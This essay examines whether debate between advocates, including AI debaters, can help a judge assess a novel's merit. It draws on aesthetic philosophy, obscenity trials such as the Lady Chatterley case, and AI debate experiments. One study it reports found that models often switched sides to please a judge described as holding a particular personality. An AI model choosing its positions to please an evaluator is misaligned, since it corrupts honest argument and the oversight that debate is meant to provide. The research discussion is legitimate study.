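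Robert Hopkins has tried to show that one perception can be a reason for another. Someone might see a figure by Botticelli as prissy because she sees it as dainty. If she came to see it as robust, it might stop looking prissy. The sadness of page 143 depends in the same way on seeing the salting as something the brother does for his sister. Suppose the opponent finds a line on page 90 in which the village council pays him to salt every path. The sadness then loses much of its support, and a judge responding to reasons should feel it weaken. If a blow to the head had caused the judge to see the page as sad, the opponent would have no such support to attack. Cross doubts that the proposal succeeds, since a critic might simply cause both perceptions. But it at least gives the opponent something to do besides describing the page in gloomier words.

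### Words that no description can guarantee

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the British philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) separates two kinds of remark that critics make. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can confirm that page 143 has fourteen sentences, but calling the page lifeless, restrained or moving requires taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things, not a personal preference. He calls such words aesthetic terms. They apply because of features that anyone can confirm, but he argues that no list of those features, however long, can guarantee that an aesthetic term applies.

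He contrasts words like "delicate" with "intelligent". Grasping complicated instructions, mastering difficult facts and solving chess problems are not strictly necessary for intelligence, but each counts only in favour of it, and nobody can deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. No similar list of features can establish that a vase is delicate. It may be pale pink, lightly mottled and gently curved and still turn out, when one sees it, to be insipid, because the features typical of delicate things are also typical of anaemic ones. Some features can even count towards opposite verdicts, as when a regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous.

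The dispute about page 143 fits this pattern, because short sentences, an uneventful scene and a narrator who names no feelings are typical of both restrained and lifeless writing. The two advocates can therefore cite the same features, and the judge can confirm them all without getting closer to a decision.

Plain features can still rule out an aesthetic term. Sibley says that a painting consisting only of a few pale bars on a pale ground cannot be garish. If the novel's admirers call it action-packed from start to finish, a reader can refute them by pointing to page 143 and the fifty-nine pages like it. Pointing to passages is therefore better for refuting an exaggerated description than for establishing a good one. But the refutation doesn't settle whether the novel is good, because a novel that is not action-packed may still be excellent.

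Sibley also imagines a man with no taste who studies what other people call delicate and works out rules from it. He often says the right thing. But someone could tell him that an ugly object was delicate and "explain" why, and he could not detect the lie. If the lie were about someone's intelligence, he could at least look for facts that did not fit. A judge who has not seen the work is almost as easy to deceive, even if his taste is excellent.

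Critics do change people's minds, and Sibley lists seven ways in which they do it. The examples here come from page 143:

1. They point out plain features, such as where the path leads.
2. They name the quality they want others to notice: "see how desolate this is".
3. They link the two, asking whether the unused path does not make the page desolate.
4. They use similes and metaphors, perhaps comparing the brother to a man laying a table for someone who has died.
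5. They make comparisons, including with versions that do not exist. Suppose the brother had written that he missed her.
6. They repeat themselves and try near-synonyms when one word fails.
7. They use tone of voice, expression and gesture.

Sibley writes of a critic's methods, such as metaphor and gesture, that "this is what succeeds if anything does". He accepts that "we cannot prove by argument that something is graceful", but finds this no more puzzling than the fact that the critic's methods cannot prove a checkmate in ten moves.

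The fifth method is probably the most useful for a debate. The judge can add the sentence "I missed her" to page 143, reread it and see whether the page gets worse. The experiment is crude, but the judge performs it himself and either advocate can propose it. Repetition and tone of voice are more worrying, because an advocate who is wrong can use them just as easily. A written debate with a word limit removes the gestures and most of the repetition. By Sibley's account, it also removes some of what helps people see, because one gesture can occasionally achieve more than a critic's words.

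All this concerns words like "restrained" and "lifeless". Sibley treats the verdict that a work is good as a separate matter in *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (1965). Even an advocate who could prove that page 143 is restrained would still have to show that restraint makes the novel better.

### Whether some qualities always count in favour

Monroe Beardsley, another American philosopher, believed that critics could argue from general criteria after all. He began by discarding two kinds of reason, which left only reasons about the work itself. The first kind appeals to the author's intentions. Readers often cannot discover these, and an author may succeed in doing something that was not worth doing, such as boring people. The second kind appeals to the reader's feelings. "It moved me" describes the reader without identifying what in the book caused the feeling.

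Beardsley accepted that most such reasons hold only in certain cases. Avci cites his example of exact perspective, which is a merit in a Rembrandt etching but whose absence is a merit in a Cézanne still life. But Beardsley thought that the particular merits all fall under three general ones: unity, complexity and the intensity of a work's "regional qualities". A regional quality belongs to a whole but not to its separate parts, like the sadness of a melody made of notes that are not sad. Jovanović (2015), in *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*, reports a strong form of his claim, that a work always becomes better if it gains in one of the three and loses nothing in the other two. Avci reads Beardsley's principles more weakly, as general tendencies. On that reading, a critic who shows that a novel is unified shows only that it is more likely to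 be good.

In either form, the criteria give the advocates a shared vocabulary. The defender argues that page 143 makes the novel more unified because the path returns in the last chapter. The opponent replies that sixty pages of this add no complexity and weaken the intensity of everything around them. The judge must decide how much unity the page adds and how much intensity it takes away, and there is no scale for either. Unity is also an awkward quality to rely on, because the experts in *Art or Artifice?* agreed on it least.

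According to Jovanović, Sibley later objected that the qualities of a work interact. A novel may be psychologically persuasive, broad in scope and politically insightful without being good, and meeting Beardsley's three criteria doesn't guarantee merit either. For example, more intense winter chapters might weaken the ending. Sibley still thought that some qualities tend on their own to make a work better or worse. A critic can fault a novel for its stereotyped characters without explanation, but a critic who praises it for them has to explain why, perhaps by showing that the book is a satire.

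This modest kind of generality is useful in a debate because it settles which advocate has to give the next explanation. If the judge comes to see page 143 as lifeless, that counts against the novel until the defender shows what purpose the lifelessness serves. Philosophers disagree about whether such a view is still a form of generalism. Bergqvist (2010), in *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All*, approaches the question through a distinction from moral philosophy, between whether there are general principles and whether a consideration counts the same way in every case.

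Noël Carroll looks for general standards that apply to works of a particular kind rather than to all works. Gilmore gives the example of a detective story, which needs a compelling detective and clues that readers can follow. If the fishing-village novel is a detective story, the opponent has a strong case, because page 143 contains no clue and comes when the investigation has stalled. If it is a novel about mourning that happens to contain a murder, the same page may be just what it needs.

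A work's kind is easier to argue about than its merit, because classifying a work is partly a claim about how it came to be written and what it was for. Some classifications are wrong. Gilmore thinks, for example, that a critic who called *Anna Karenina* a picaresque novel would struggle to make its plot fit. But a work can belong to two kinds at once, as *The Turn of the Screw* is both a ghost story and a psychological novella. A work can also succeed by rejecting the standards of its kind. And if the defender wins the argument, she has shown that the novel is good of its kind, which may not help a prize jury much in comparing it with a comic novel.

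### Reasons to read in a certain way

More recent accounts start from the question of what a critic's reason is a reason for. Cross answers that it is usually a reason to do something. He takes the idea from Paul Ziff, who held that a work is good if and only if some way of engaging with it is worthwhile for its own sake. Ziff said that to call a Mondrian flat is to tell people to look at it spatially. Cross extends this beyond looking. For instance, pointing out the rich inner lives of George Eliot's characters invites the reader to empathise with them. John Berger, writing about Turner's *Snowstorm*, urged viewers to let the eye sink into the storm and to compare the painting with earlier landscapes. He didn't need to argue that it was a masterpiece, because people already accepted that.

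The defender of page 143 would then be saying something like "read this slowly, and keep in mind whom he is not mentioning". The judge can check this advice by following it. If reading the page that way is rewarding, the judge has also learned something about the novel's value, since Cross regards a genuine reason to engage with a work as an excellent sign that it has some kind of value.

On Cross's account, a reason can also hold for some readers and not for others. He describes how a woman's outstretched hands in a Poussin painting reminded the art historian T. J. Clark of his mother. Clark asked himself whether the association belonged to the painting and decided that it did not. If page 143 is rewarding only for readers who have spent a winter with someone in mourning, the defender has a real reason to read it her way, but that reason may not apply to this judge. An honest advocate would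 have to say which readers she is speaking for, but the rules of a debate give her little incentive to.

Hopkins objects that a comedian could teach people to enjoy an opera aria by finding it ridiculous. The comedian would give them a reason to listen in a certain way but would hide what the aria is like, whereas a critic tries to reveal it. Cross replies that critics should offer only reasons connected with appreciating a work as art. Gorodeisky (2021), in *Must Reasons Be Either Theoretical or Practical?*, argues that this reply concedes the point, because it uses appreciation to explain which actions count. She concludes that critics mainly give reasons for appreciation itself, which are reasons for neither belief nor action.

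Reasons for appreciating a work differ from reasons for belief because appreciation requires more than a true belief. Someone who believes that Oedipus is pitiful but feels no pity has failed to respond to him properly. Reasons for appreciation also differ from reasons for action, because an action is justified by what is good about doing it, while appreciation has to be justified by something in the work. People also cannot appreciate a book at will. If page 143 will make you a more patient reader, that may be a good reason to read the page, but it is no reason to admire it, and a judge should disregard it when deciding whether the novel is good.

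Gorodeisky supports her view with essays that try to share an experience of a painting, such as Edward Snow's on Bruegel's *Children's Games*. A debate is closer to a review, and Cross concedes that reviewers may well be giving evidence for a verdict. Gorodeisky also accepts that a true belief about a work is better than a false one, so a judge who votes for the right novel without enjoying it has still achieved something, though less than a critic like Snow would hope for.

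### Judging a book one has not read

Many of these philosophers think the judge must see the work for himself. Richard Wollheim stated the general rule, now known as the acquaintance principle, that a judgement about a work's aesthetic character must rest on first-hand experience of it. The principle is a problem for any debate in which the judge cannot see the work, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Hiding the story from the judge may make for a fair test when the debate is about a fact in the story, such as who stole the money, but it makes for a poor test if the debate is about the story's quality.

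The principle is too strict if it bans forming any opinion. Page (2025), in *Aesthetic Communication*, examines Michael Tanner's argument for it, which is that people cannot understand aesthetic terms without experience of the work in question. But someone who has seen other graceful dancers knows what it means to call a new one graceful, just as someone who has seen red things understands a description of a red car. The orthodox view among philosophers used to be that another person's word could not be a reason to believe something about a work's aesthetic qualities, but Page reports that this view has declined rapidly. If an expert says that a building's design is elegant, that seems to be some reason to think so, and people often choose novels on such grounds.

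Gorodeisky's position explains which part of the principle still holds. A person can believe a critic who says that a novel deserves appreciation, but cannot appreciate the novel just because the critic says so.

Page adds that some remarks are hard even to understand without the work. His example is another passage from Clark's book on the Poussin painting of a snake devouring a dead man in a landscape. Clark finds the painting balanced in a way that no other painting is. The balance centres on a brightly lit woman on the path, whose "beckoning lightness" lets the picture accommodate the darkness of the snake. Someone who has never seen the painting can learn from this that it is balanced, but can't easily tell whether the light makes up for the dark or merely holds it off, or what it means for lightness to beckon. Clark is trying to say something very precise in figurative language, and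 his words also depend on his interpretation of the whole picture.

Isenberg thought that words could only direct the eye towards such a quality. Page thinks that words can specify it, but that people will usually fail to grasp the quality specified unless they have seen the work, or a good reproduction, and can at least partly adopt the critic's understanding of it. He allows that someone who hasn't seen the work may guess correctly. He takes readers to have understood the critic's claim when they can put it into other words, accurately and in detail. A debate could borrow this test by asking the judge to restate each advocate's main claim before voting.

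The defender of the fishing-village novel might say that the winter chapters make readers share the brother's waiting, so that they feel relief on page 280 and are ashamed of it. A judge who has not read the book can understand this argument and learn that the defender sees a connection between the slow middle and the ending, but he cannot tell whether readers actually feel ashamed.

Quoting page 143 in full gives someone who hasn't read the book first-hand experience of that page, whereas describing a painting doesn't give first-hand experience of the painting. That person can fairly conclude that the page's sentences are well made or clumsy, reject a description that the page contradicts, or notice that one advocate has misread it. But they haven't read the 142 pages before it, and the dispute is about what page 143 is like for someone who has just read those pages.

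A judge who has not read the novel cannot make up for that by trusting the advocates. A critic's opinion is some evidence of a novel's quality because she presumably holds it. But if the organisers assign the sides, an advocate told to praise the novel will do so whatever she thinks of it, so her praise is no evidence that it is good. The judge is left with the facts about the text that he can check and the opinions of any critics who were free to choose their side.

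A judge who has read the novel can also reread page 143, first with the empty school in mind and then as sixty pages' worth of delay, and see which reading holds up against the other advocate's objections. If the page now strikes him as sad, he has his own reason to rate it more highly, and he can say which details the sadness depends on. If it still seems lifeless after a fair attempt, he has some evidence against it, though the fault may be his. Sibley notes that a critic who has tried everything may decide that her audience lacks sensitivity. She will sometimes be right, but any losing advocate can make the same claim.

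## From chosen passages to a verdict on the whole

Suppose the judge rereads page 143 with the empty school in mind and still finds it lifeless. The opponent quotes four more pages from the winter chapters, and the judge agrees that they are lifeless too. The fourth premise of the case for debate is that he can use points like these to reach a sounder verdict on the novel than he held before. All five points may be true and still mislead him, because the pages may have an effect within the novel that they lack when read alone, and because the opponent picked them.

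### Wholes and the sum of their parts

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. His main example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. Moore thought the object has very little value if nobody is aware of it, and bare awareness also has very little, but the enjoyment of beauty is among the best things there are.

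On his account, the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, plus a further amount, positive or negative, that comes from their combination. Suppose the sixty winter pages are worth −6 by themselves and the other 240 pages are worth 20. If the long wait makes the ending more powerful, the combination might add 10, and the novel is worth 24. In a thriller whose other pages are also worth 20, the same sixty pages only delay the chase, so the combination takes away 4 and the book is worth 10. Cutting the winter would leave each book at 20, which improves the thriller but makes the novel worse. Nobody can measure these amounts, but the example shows how one feature can be a merit in one work and a defect in another.

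Moore insisted that a part keeps its own value wherever it appears, so page 143 is equally dull in both books and only the combination differs. Many critics would say instead that the page itself becomes moving in the novel. Jonathan Dancy has defended a similar view about value in general. The disagreement makes little difference to a judge, because on either view they cannot work out what the page does for the novel by reading it alone.

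A defender can also use organic unity as an excuse, calling any dull page necessary. She should at least have to name what depends on that page. If she says that the relief on page 280 depends on the winter chapters, she has made a claim about two places in the book that someone could test. The judge has already read the winter chapters, but a second reader could try a copy without them and report whether the ending still works.

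### Five weak pages

Even if combinations never mattered, the opponent's five pages would be poor evidence. Suppose every page is either weak or strong, and any reader can tell which. A good 300-page novel has 30 weak pages (10%), and a poor one has 120 (40%). The judge has one of these novels and thinks it equally likely to be good or poor.

If he opens the book at random, he has a 40% chance of finding a weak page in a poor novel and a 10% chance in a good one. A weak page found this way therefore favours "poor" by four to one, and he should now be 80% confident that the novel is poor. Five weak pages chosen by a hostile critic don't help him decide, because both novels contain at least five and a critic who looks hard enough will find them in either.

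| What the judge sees | Chance if the novel is good | Chance if it is poor | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page drawn at random is weak | 10% | 40% | Poor, 4 to 1 |
| Five pages drawn at random are all weak | 0.0007% | 1% | Poor, about 1,300 to 1 |
| A hostile critic produces five weak pages | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| An admirer produces five strong pages | 100% | 100% | Neither |

The pages in the second and third rows could be the same five pages, selected in different ways. A judge who treats the critic's selection as a random draw will become almost certain that a good novel is poor.

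Passages chosen by a hostile critic can still sometimes be informative. The good novel has only 30 weak pages, so a critic who produces a 31st has shown that the novel is not the good one, although a debate with a word limit would end before then. A critic who searches for a week and returns with only two weak pages has given strong evidence that the novel is good. The worst page may also be evidence. If weak pages are no worse on average in one novel than in the other, the worst of 120 will be worse than the worst of 30 four times out of five. But the judge has only one of the novels, and would need some idea of how bad the worst page of a good novel usually is.

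### What a reply can restore

The defender can supply context, for example by telling the judge that the path on page 143 leads to an empty school. If that changes how the page reads, the opponent may have four weak pages instead of five. This helps with organic unity, but only for the connections the defender thinks of and has room to explain.

She can also quote five strong pages in return, but in the example this adds nothing, because even the poor novel has 180 strong pages. One lively page refutes the claim that the prose is lifeless throughout, but her opponent can then claim that it is usually lifeless, which no single page can refute.

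The most useful reply is therefore a claim about how typical the quoted pages are. Suppose the defender says that the five pages all come from one sixty-page stretch and that nothing like them occurs elsewhere. The dispute is then about how often weak pages occur, which the judge can check by drawing pages himself. If he draws ten at random and calls the novel poor when three or more are weak, he will be right about 93% of the good novels and 84% of the poor ones. He could not estimate the rate from ten pages chosen by the advocates, five each.

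Neither advocate has a reason to pick a typical page, so the rules of the debate would have to require a random draw. The judge would still see each page without the pages before it. He also has to read the whole book and weigh for himself how much an excellent ending makes up for a slow middle, because he can't learn that from any number of separate pages.

### Marked passages in court

Courts had to deal with chosen passages long before anyone proposed debates between machines, because prosecutors of obscene books read out the worst pages. Obscenity differs from a lack of literary merit, but it can also be a claim about a whole book, and merit gradually became a reason for allowing a book.

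The English case of *R v Hicklin* (1868) concerned *The Confessional Unmasked*, an anti-Catholic pamphlet. About half dealt with theological controversy, and the other half quoted sexually explicit material about confession. Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether "the matter charged as obscenity" tended "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences". *A Tendency to Deprave and Corrupt* (Gillers, 2007) traces how American courts adopted this test with little regard for the facts of the case. In a New York trial of 1879, the prosecutor marked passages in *Cupid's Yokes*, a 23-page attack on marriage in which, according to Gillers, nothing could have titillated anyone. The judge told the jurors they could confine their attention to those passages. They convicted D. M. Bennett, who had mailed the pamphlet, and he went to prison for thirteen months.

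Courts judged James Joyce's *Ulysses* first as an excerpt and later as a whole. In 1921 a New York court convicted Margaret Anderson and Jane Heap for printing part of one chapter in their magazine. Their lawyer, John Quinn, had wanted to wait for the finished book, which he thought would stand a better chance when judged as a whole. The finished book was far more explicit than the excerpt, but its American publisher, Random House, won the case. The publisher had arranged for customs officers to seize a copy from Paris with favourable reviews pasted inside, so that the judge would see them.

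That judge was John Woolsey. In *United States of America v. One Book Called "Ulysses"* (1933), he explains that he read the whole novel once and the passages the government complained of several times. He writes that each word contributes "like a bit of mosaic" to Joyce's picture, which is close to Moore's idea. After deciding that the book as a whole did not excite lust, he put the question to two friends separately, and both agreed. Neither knew he had asked the other, but Woolsey had chosen them both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

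The government appealed and lost by two votes to one. Augustus Hand (1934), writing for the majority in *United States v. One Book Entitled Ulysses*, conceded that many long passages were obscene by any fair definition, but held that the proper test was the book's "dominant effect". He named three kinds of evidence of that effect. One was the relevance of the passages to the theme. The other two, which resemble Hume's criteria, were the book's reputation among approved critics and, for an old book, the verdict of the past.

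Hand also relied on New York judge William Andrews's earlier opinion in a case about a French novel. Andrews had observed that a similar selection of paragraphs from Chaucer, or even the Bible, might break the law if printed separately. The chosen-pages example uses the same reasoning. If a hostile reader could compile such a list from books that nobody wants to ban, the list cannot show that this book is different.

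The dissenting judge, Martin Manton, thought the decision depended entirely on the objectionable pages. He listed 33 of them, about 4% of a book of at least 765 pages, and nearly half come from page 719 onwards. Those pages are enough if a book is obscene whenever it contains obscene pages, because a single one then proves the case. They are much weaker evidence if the question is what the novel does as a whole. An advocate who quotes passages can therefore gain a great deal by persuading the judge to ask Manton's question instead of Hand's.

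Judging a book as a whole did not always work in its favour. In 1929 a New York magistrate accepted that Radclyffe Hall's *The Well of Loneliness*, a novel about a lesbian, had literary merit and treated its incidents with some restraint. But he objected to its central theme, a plea for tolerance, and thought that the literary setting gave the incidents "great force and poignancy", so he counted against the book the qualities a defender would have praised. Three other judges later acquitted the publisher.

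### Whose standard of value

The US Supreme Court rejected the Hicklin test in 1957. In *Miller v. California* (1973), it set out three conditions that a work must meet before a state can ban it as obscene:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work, taken as a whole, appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
2. The work depicts sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
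3. The work, taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The second condition omits the words "taken as a whole", so a prosecutor can still rely on particular pages to meet it. The third condition is a judgement of merit, and *Miller* left open whose standards a jury should use for it.

In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that jurors in obscenity trials should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the material as a whole. Two attendants at adult bookshops had sold magazines to detectives, and the trial courts had told jurors to assess the magazines' value by the standards of ordinary adults in Illinois. The Supreme Court rejected that instruction because a work's value does not vary from place to place with how many people there accept it.

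Under the ruling, offensiveness depends on the community, but a majority can be wrong about merit. The ruling gives jurors little guidance on recognising the reasonable person, who resembles one of Hume's true judges without the practice or the delicate taste. Justice Stevens, dissenting, worried that jurors would assume the reasonable people were the majority who saw no value in the work. Justice Scalia voted with the Court but doubted that reasonableness had much to do with aesthetics. He thought "there is no use litigating about" taste because there is no use arguing about it.

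### *Lady Chatterley* at the Old Bailey

Britain used a statute to abandon the test of isolated passages. Under the UK Parliament's *Obscene Publications Act, 1959* (1959), an article is obscene if its effect, "taken as a whole", tends to deprave and corrupt its likely readers. If the article contains several distinct items, the effect of any one item is enough, so a prosecutor can single out a story in a magazine but not a chapter in a novel. Publishing an obscene book is still allowed if it is for the public good, for example because of the book's literary merit, and either side may call experts on that point. Adelaide Magazine's *Re-reading the Lady Chatterley Trials After 60 Years* (2020) notes that the Act does not define an expert.

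In 1960 Penguin Books tested the law with a cheap, uncut edition of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, about an affair between a baronet's wife and a gamekeeper. The Crown prosecuted, and the jurors read the whole novel before hearing the witnesses. The defence called 35 witnesses, including the novelists E. M. Forster and Rebecca West, the critics Graham Hough and Richard Hoggart, and the Bishop of Woolwich. The Crown called no literary experts. Some of the evidence concerned who should read the book rather than how good it was. NZ Press Association's *Teachers And Lecturer Praise Lawrence Novel* reported that a schoolmistress recommended it for girls of 17.

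Mervyn Griffith-Jones, who led the prosecution, attacked the book's merit by cross-examining the defence witnesses, largely about individual passages. The critic Walter Allen, who testified, described the experience days after the verdict in *View from the witness box* (1960, reprinted in 2020). Griffith-Jones asked Hough whether he found a certain passage shocking, and Hough replied that literary critics do not use the word. Other witnesses had to assess the merit of single passages or sentences out of context. Allen thought they must have longed to ask Griffith-Jones about the merit of "Never, never, never, never, never!", a line that an old man says over his daughter's body in *King Lear* but that out of context is only one word repeated five times.

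The witnesses replied with broader context. West argued that the paralysed, impotent baronet stands for the impotent culture of his time, which would make the affair part of an argument about England. Griffith-Jones suggested that a woman of her learning could read such things into the book and asked whether the average reader would find any allegory there, but he did not show that she had misread it. Allen answers that readers who have never heard the word "allegorical" will still sense that the baronet stands for more than himself. The only evidence either side produced for this claim about how people read was the witnesses' own opinions.

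The passage most dangerous to Penguin's defence, on page 258, hardly came up at the trial. It alludes to anal sex, which was then a crime even between husband and wife. According to The Conversation's *How huge gamble by Lady Chatterley lawyers changed obscenity law forever*, one of Penguin's lawyers, Jeremy Hutchinson, feared the page would make the case much harder to win, but his colleagues bet that the prosecution would not notice it. Griffith-Jones, prosecuting, cross-examined only 14 of the 35 witnesses and asked none of them about it. He read the passage out in his closing speech, when no witness could respond, and told the jury that it was not easy to know what Lawrence was driving at. A debate relies on opponents to find the strongest objection, but Griffith-Jones did not understand the passage he was reading, and the defence had every reason not to explain it.

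Penguin chose its witnesses much as a critic chooses passages. Graham Greene did not think the book obscene but doubted its quality, and TheCollector's *R v Penguin Books Ltd* reports that he asked not to testify in case he had to make a damaging admission. A good defence team choosing from all of literary London could probably have found 35 admirers for many lesser novels. Unlike advocates with assigned sides, the witnesses believed what they said, and some of their evidence went against their side's interest. Allen reports that most took pains to say that this was not Lawrence's best book.

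The jury acquitted after three hours, but a verdict of not guilty comes without reasons, so it does not establish that the novel has literary merit. The jurors may have found that the book was not obscene, in which case they never reached the question of merit. They may have found it obscene but good enough to justify publication. Or they may have reacted to the prosecutor, Griffith-Jones, who asked them on the first day whether they would wish their wives or servants to read the book. Some of them laughed, as Christopher Hilliard recounts in *Is It a Book That You Would Even Wish Your Wife...* (2013). Three of the jurors were women, and few British families still had live-in servants. Gerald Gardiner, for the defence, used the remark to argue that people with little money should be free to read what the rich could. Partisan Review's *London Letter* (1961) suggests that the jurors may also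 have disliked hearing so often that they were not intellectuals.

The acquittal shows that twelve people who had read the whole novel and heard the prosecution's chosen passages unanimously declined to convict its publisher. But it is weak evidence about debate over merit, because only one side called witnesses on that question. An article in CrimeReads points out that Gardiner asked the jurors both to stand up for the freedom of ordinary readers and to defer to experts. The verdict doesn't show which request they granted.

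### Concepts that are hard to put into words

Allen compared the witnesses under cross-examination to people discussing a painting with a colour-blind man. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured a similar difficulty between AI models. They took 1,270 concepts that people use in judging jokes, stories, peer reviews and other writing, and tested how well one model could convey each concept to another:

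1. The first model receives a description of a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labels a set of texts yes or no.
2. The second model sees only the texts and labels, and writes a rule that would have produced them.
3. The first model applies that rule to new texts.
4. The researchers measure how closely the new labels match those from the original description.

They repeated this with pairs drawn from 14 models of different sizes and looked at how the match improved as the models became more capable. For 321 concepts, the match had already reached a threshold they set by testing simple rules that a computer can check. Local patterns, such as the set-up and punchline of a joke, were especially common among these. For another 884, the match was still improving with the strongest of the 14 models. Many of these concerned whole-text structure, such as whether the rules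 of an invented world stay consistent across a story. For the remaining 65, the match levelled off below the threshold. Many of these, including comic voice, depend on who is writing and for whom. All 65 stayed below the threshold with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, and adding examples to the descriptions hardly helped.

If this carries over to debate, AI advocates will convey a point about one joke more easily than a point about the coherence of a whole novel, and the judge may hear more about what is easy to convey than about what matters most. The experiment did not test this directly, because the second model had to work out a concept from labels, whereas a judge in a debate hears explanations and can reread the book. A wrong rule also scores well if both models can state it and apply it consistently. The grouping of individual concepts is uncertain too, since 163 of the 1,270 had less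 than a 60% chance of landing in the same group when the researchers resampled their data.

People do not have the same limits as models. Of the 65 concepts on which models levelled off, Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of those (76%). For instance, trained annotators largely agreed about whom a dark joke targets (a kappa of 0.72), while they agreed poorly about whether a joke's premise was original (0.19). Human studies also covered 679 of the concepts that models could already convey or were getting better at conveying, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. Two models may therefore understand each other well when they discuss the quality of an argument, even if human readers disagree about how good it is.

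## Whether the better case or the better arguer wins

The judge may vote for the fishing-village novel after a debate because its defender had the better case, because she was the better arguer, or because the judge already liked slow, sad books and would have voted the same way whoever spoke. The third premise of the case for debate is that the better side has the advantage when both sides argue well. That holds only if the quality of the case matters more than the speaker's skill or the judge's taste.

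### Arguing for what one believes

Irving and colleagues expected debaters to find it harder to keep up a lie than to expose one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that someone is lying only if she believes that what she says is false, whereas earlier experiments recorded only whether it was false. An advocate who sincerely holds a mistaken view is not lying, and might defend it as well as her opponent defends the truth. The researchers therefore held debates on questions with no answer key and compared how well AI models argued for and against their own opinions.

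The researchers first measured the models' opinions. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Fifty were contentious questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Each model answered each question five times, then answered reworded versions. The researchers dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145, and treated a model's usual answer as its belief. They admit this is a fairly weak way to measure belief.

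Next, they described a judge whose personality clashed with the model's own answer, and asked the model which side it would like to defend. If a model had put duty before revenge, for example, they told it that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but rarely switched when they were given no description. The actual judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and given no personality. The experiment therefore shows that the models tried to please the judge, but it didn't test whether doing so would have persuaded a vindictive one.

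Every model then debated every other on all 145 questions, and each side had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, both sides wrote each turn without seeing what the other was writing, and each pair argued the question twice, switching sides. In sequential debates, the second speaker read the first speaker's turn before replying and had the last word. The table gives the results of the simultaneous debates.

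| Model | Wins against o3 | Against Claude Sonnet 4 | Against GPT-4o | Against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 61% | 69% | 80% | +110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | – | 56% | 63% | +12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 44% | – | 56% | −35.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 37% | 44% | – | −88.3 |

Elo ratings come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the chance that the first one wins is:

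1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The gap of about 98 points between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 predicts that o3 will win 64% of their debates, close to the 61% it won. Because the models swapped sides, these differences reflect persuasive skill rather than luck in which side each model was given. If o3 defended one novel and Gemini 2.0 Flash defended another, a judge would have good reason to worry that the verdict depended on which model defended which book.

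All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own answers. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when each defended its own answer, but it fell behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its own answer.

Speaking second also helped in five of the six model pairings, with the second speaker winning significantly more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pair held 290 sequential debates, so a judge with no preference for either position would have given the second speaker about 145 wins, and seldom more than 162.

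Carro and colleagues also asked another AI model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though the models won more debates when they argued for what they believed. The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and can lead to more elaborate stories, though they doubt that findings about human liars carry over to AI.

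A simpler explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters' beliefs before the debates began. Some of the dilemmas are easy, such as whether a judge in a criminal case should take a large bribe to let the defendant go. The four models said no, and Claude 3.5 Haiku would presumably say no as well, so an advocate for refusing the bribe can win with a mediocre speech, even against a more ingenious one.

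On a typical question, the judge chose the same side in 84.5% of simultaneous debates. Random choices would have averaged about 58%. A judge who always preferred the better arguer would have chosen each side half the time, because every pair of debaters exchanged sides. The side being argued therefore mattered far more than who argued it. Carro and colleagues think the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part, but they did not measure those beliefs.

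The experiment still gives some support to the third premise. If an AI model's opinions are usually right, and it argues better for what it believes, the better side will tend to win. But without an answer key nobody knows whether the opinions were right, and a model with a mistaken opinion would have the same advantage when defending it. Models were more persuasive about their own beliefs even in consultancy, where no opponent could expose a lie, so the advantage does not seem to depend on lies being easy to refute. The questions were also moral and political. A debater who argues against taking bribes can appeal to a rule that nearly everyone accepts, and critics have few such rules about novels.

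### What the judge already thinks

Human voters seem just as attached to their opinions. For *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2018), Durmus and Cardie collected 67,315 debates from debate.org, where two users argue in writing and others award them points for arguments, sources, conduct and spelling. Many users state their politics on their profiles. For debates between a conservative and a liberal, the researchers tried to predict which debater each conservative or liberal voter would favour.

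On political topics, predictions based on whether the voter and debater shared an ideology were right 80.4% of the time. Predictions based on language, including rhetorical questions, politeness and signs of evidence, were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for always naming the side that won more votes overall. Combining ideology and language raised accuracy only to 81.8%.

This comparison is slightly biased against language. A prediction from the text is the same for every voter in a debate, so it must be wrong about some of them whenever they disagree, and even the best possible one would have reached only 75.4% accuracy. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, which may have encouraged them to favor their own side.

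Durmus and Cardie found that prior beliefs mattered less among voters who had switched sides. In debates about religion between, say, an atheist and a Christian, shared religion and the best combination of language features each predicted with 65.4% accuracy which debater had convinced these voters, against a baseline of 56.1%. Someone who loves slow novels may be like the partisan voters, and the advocates' speeches may matter mostly for readers with less firm opinions.

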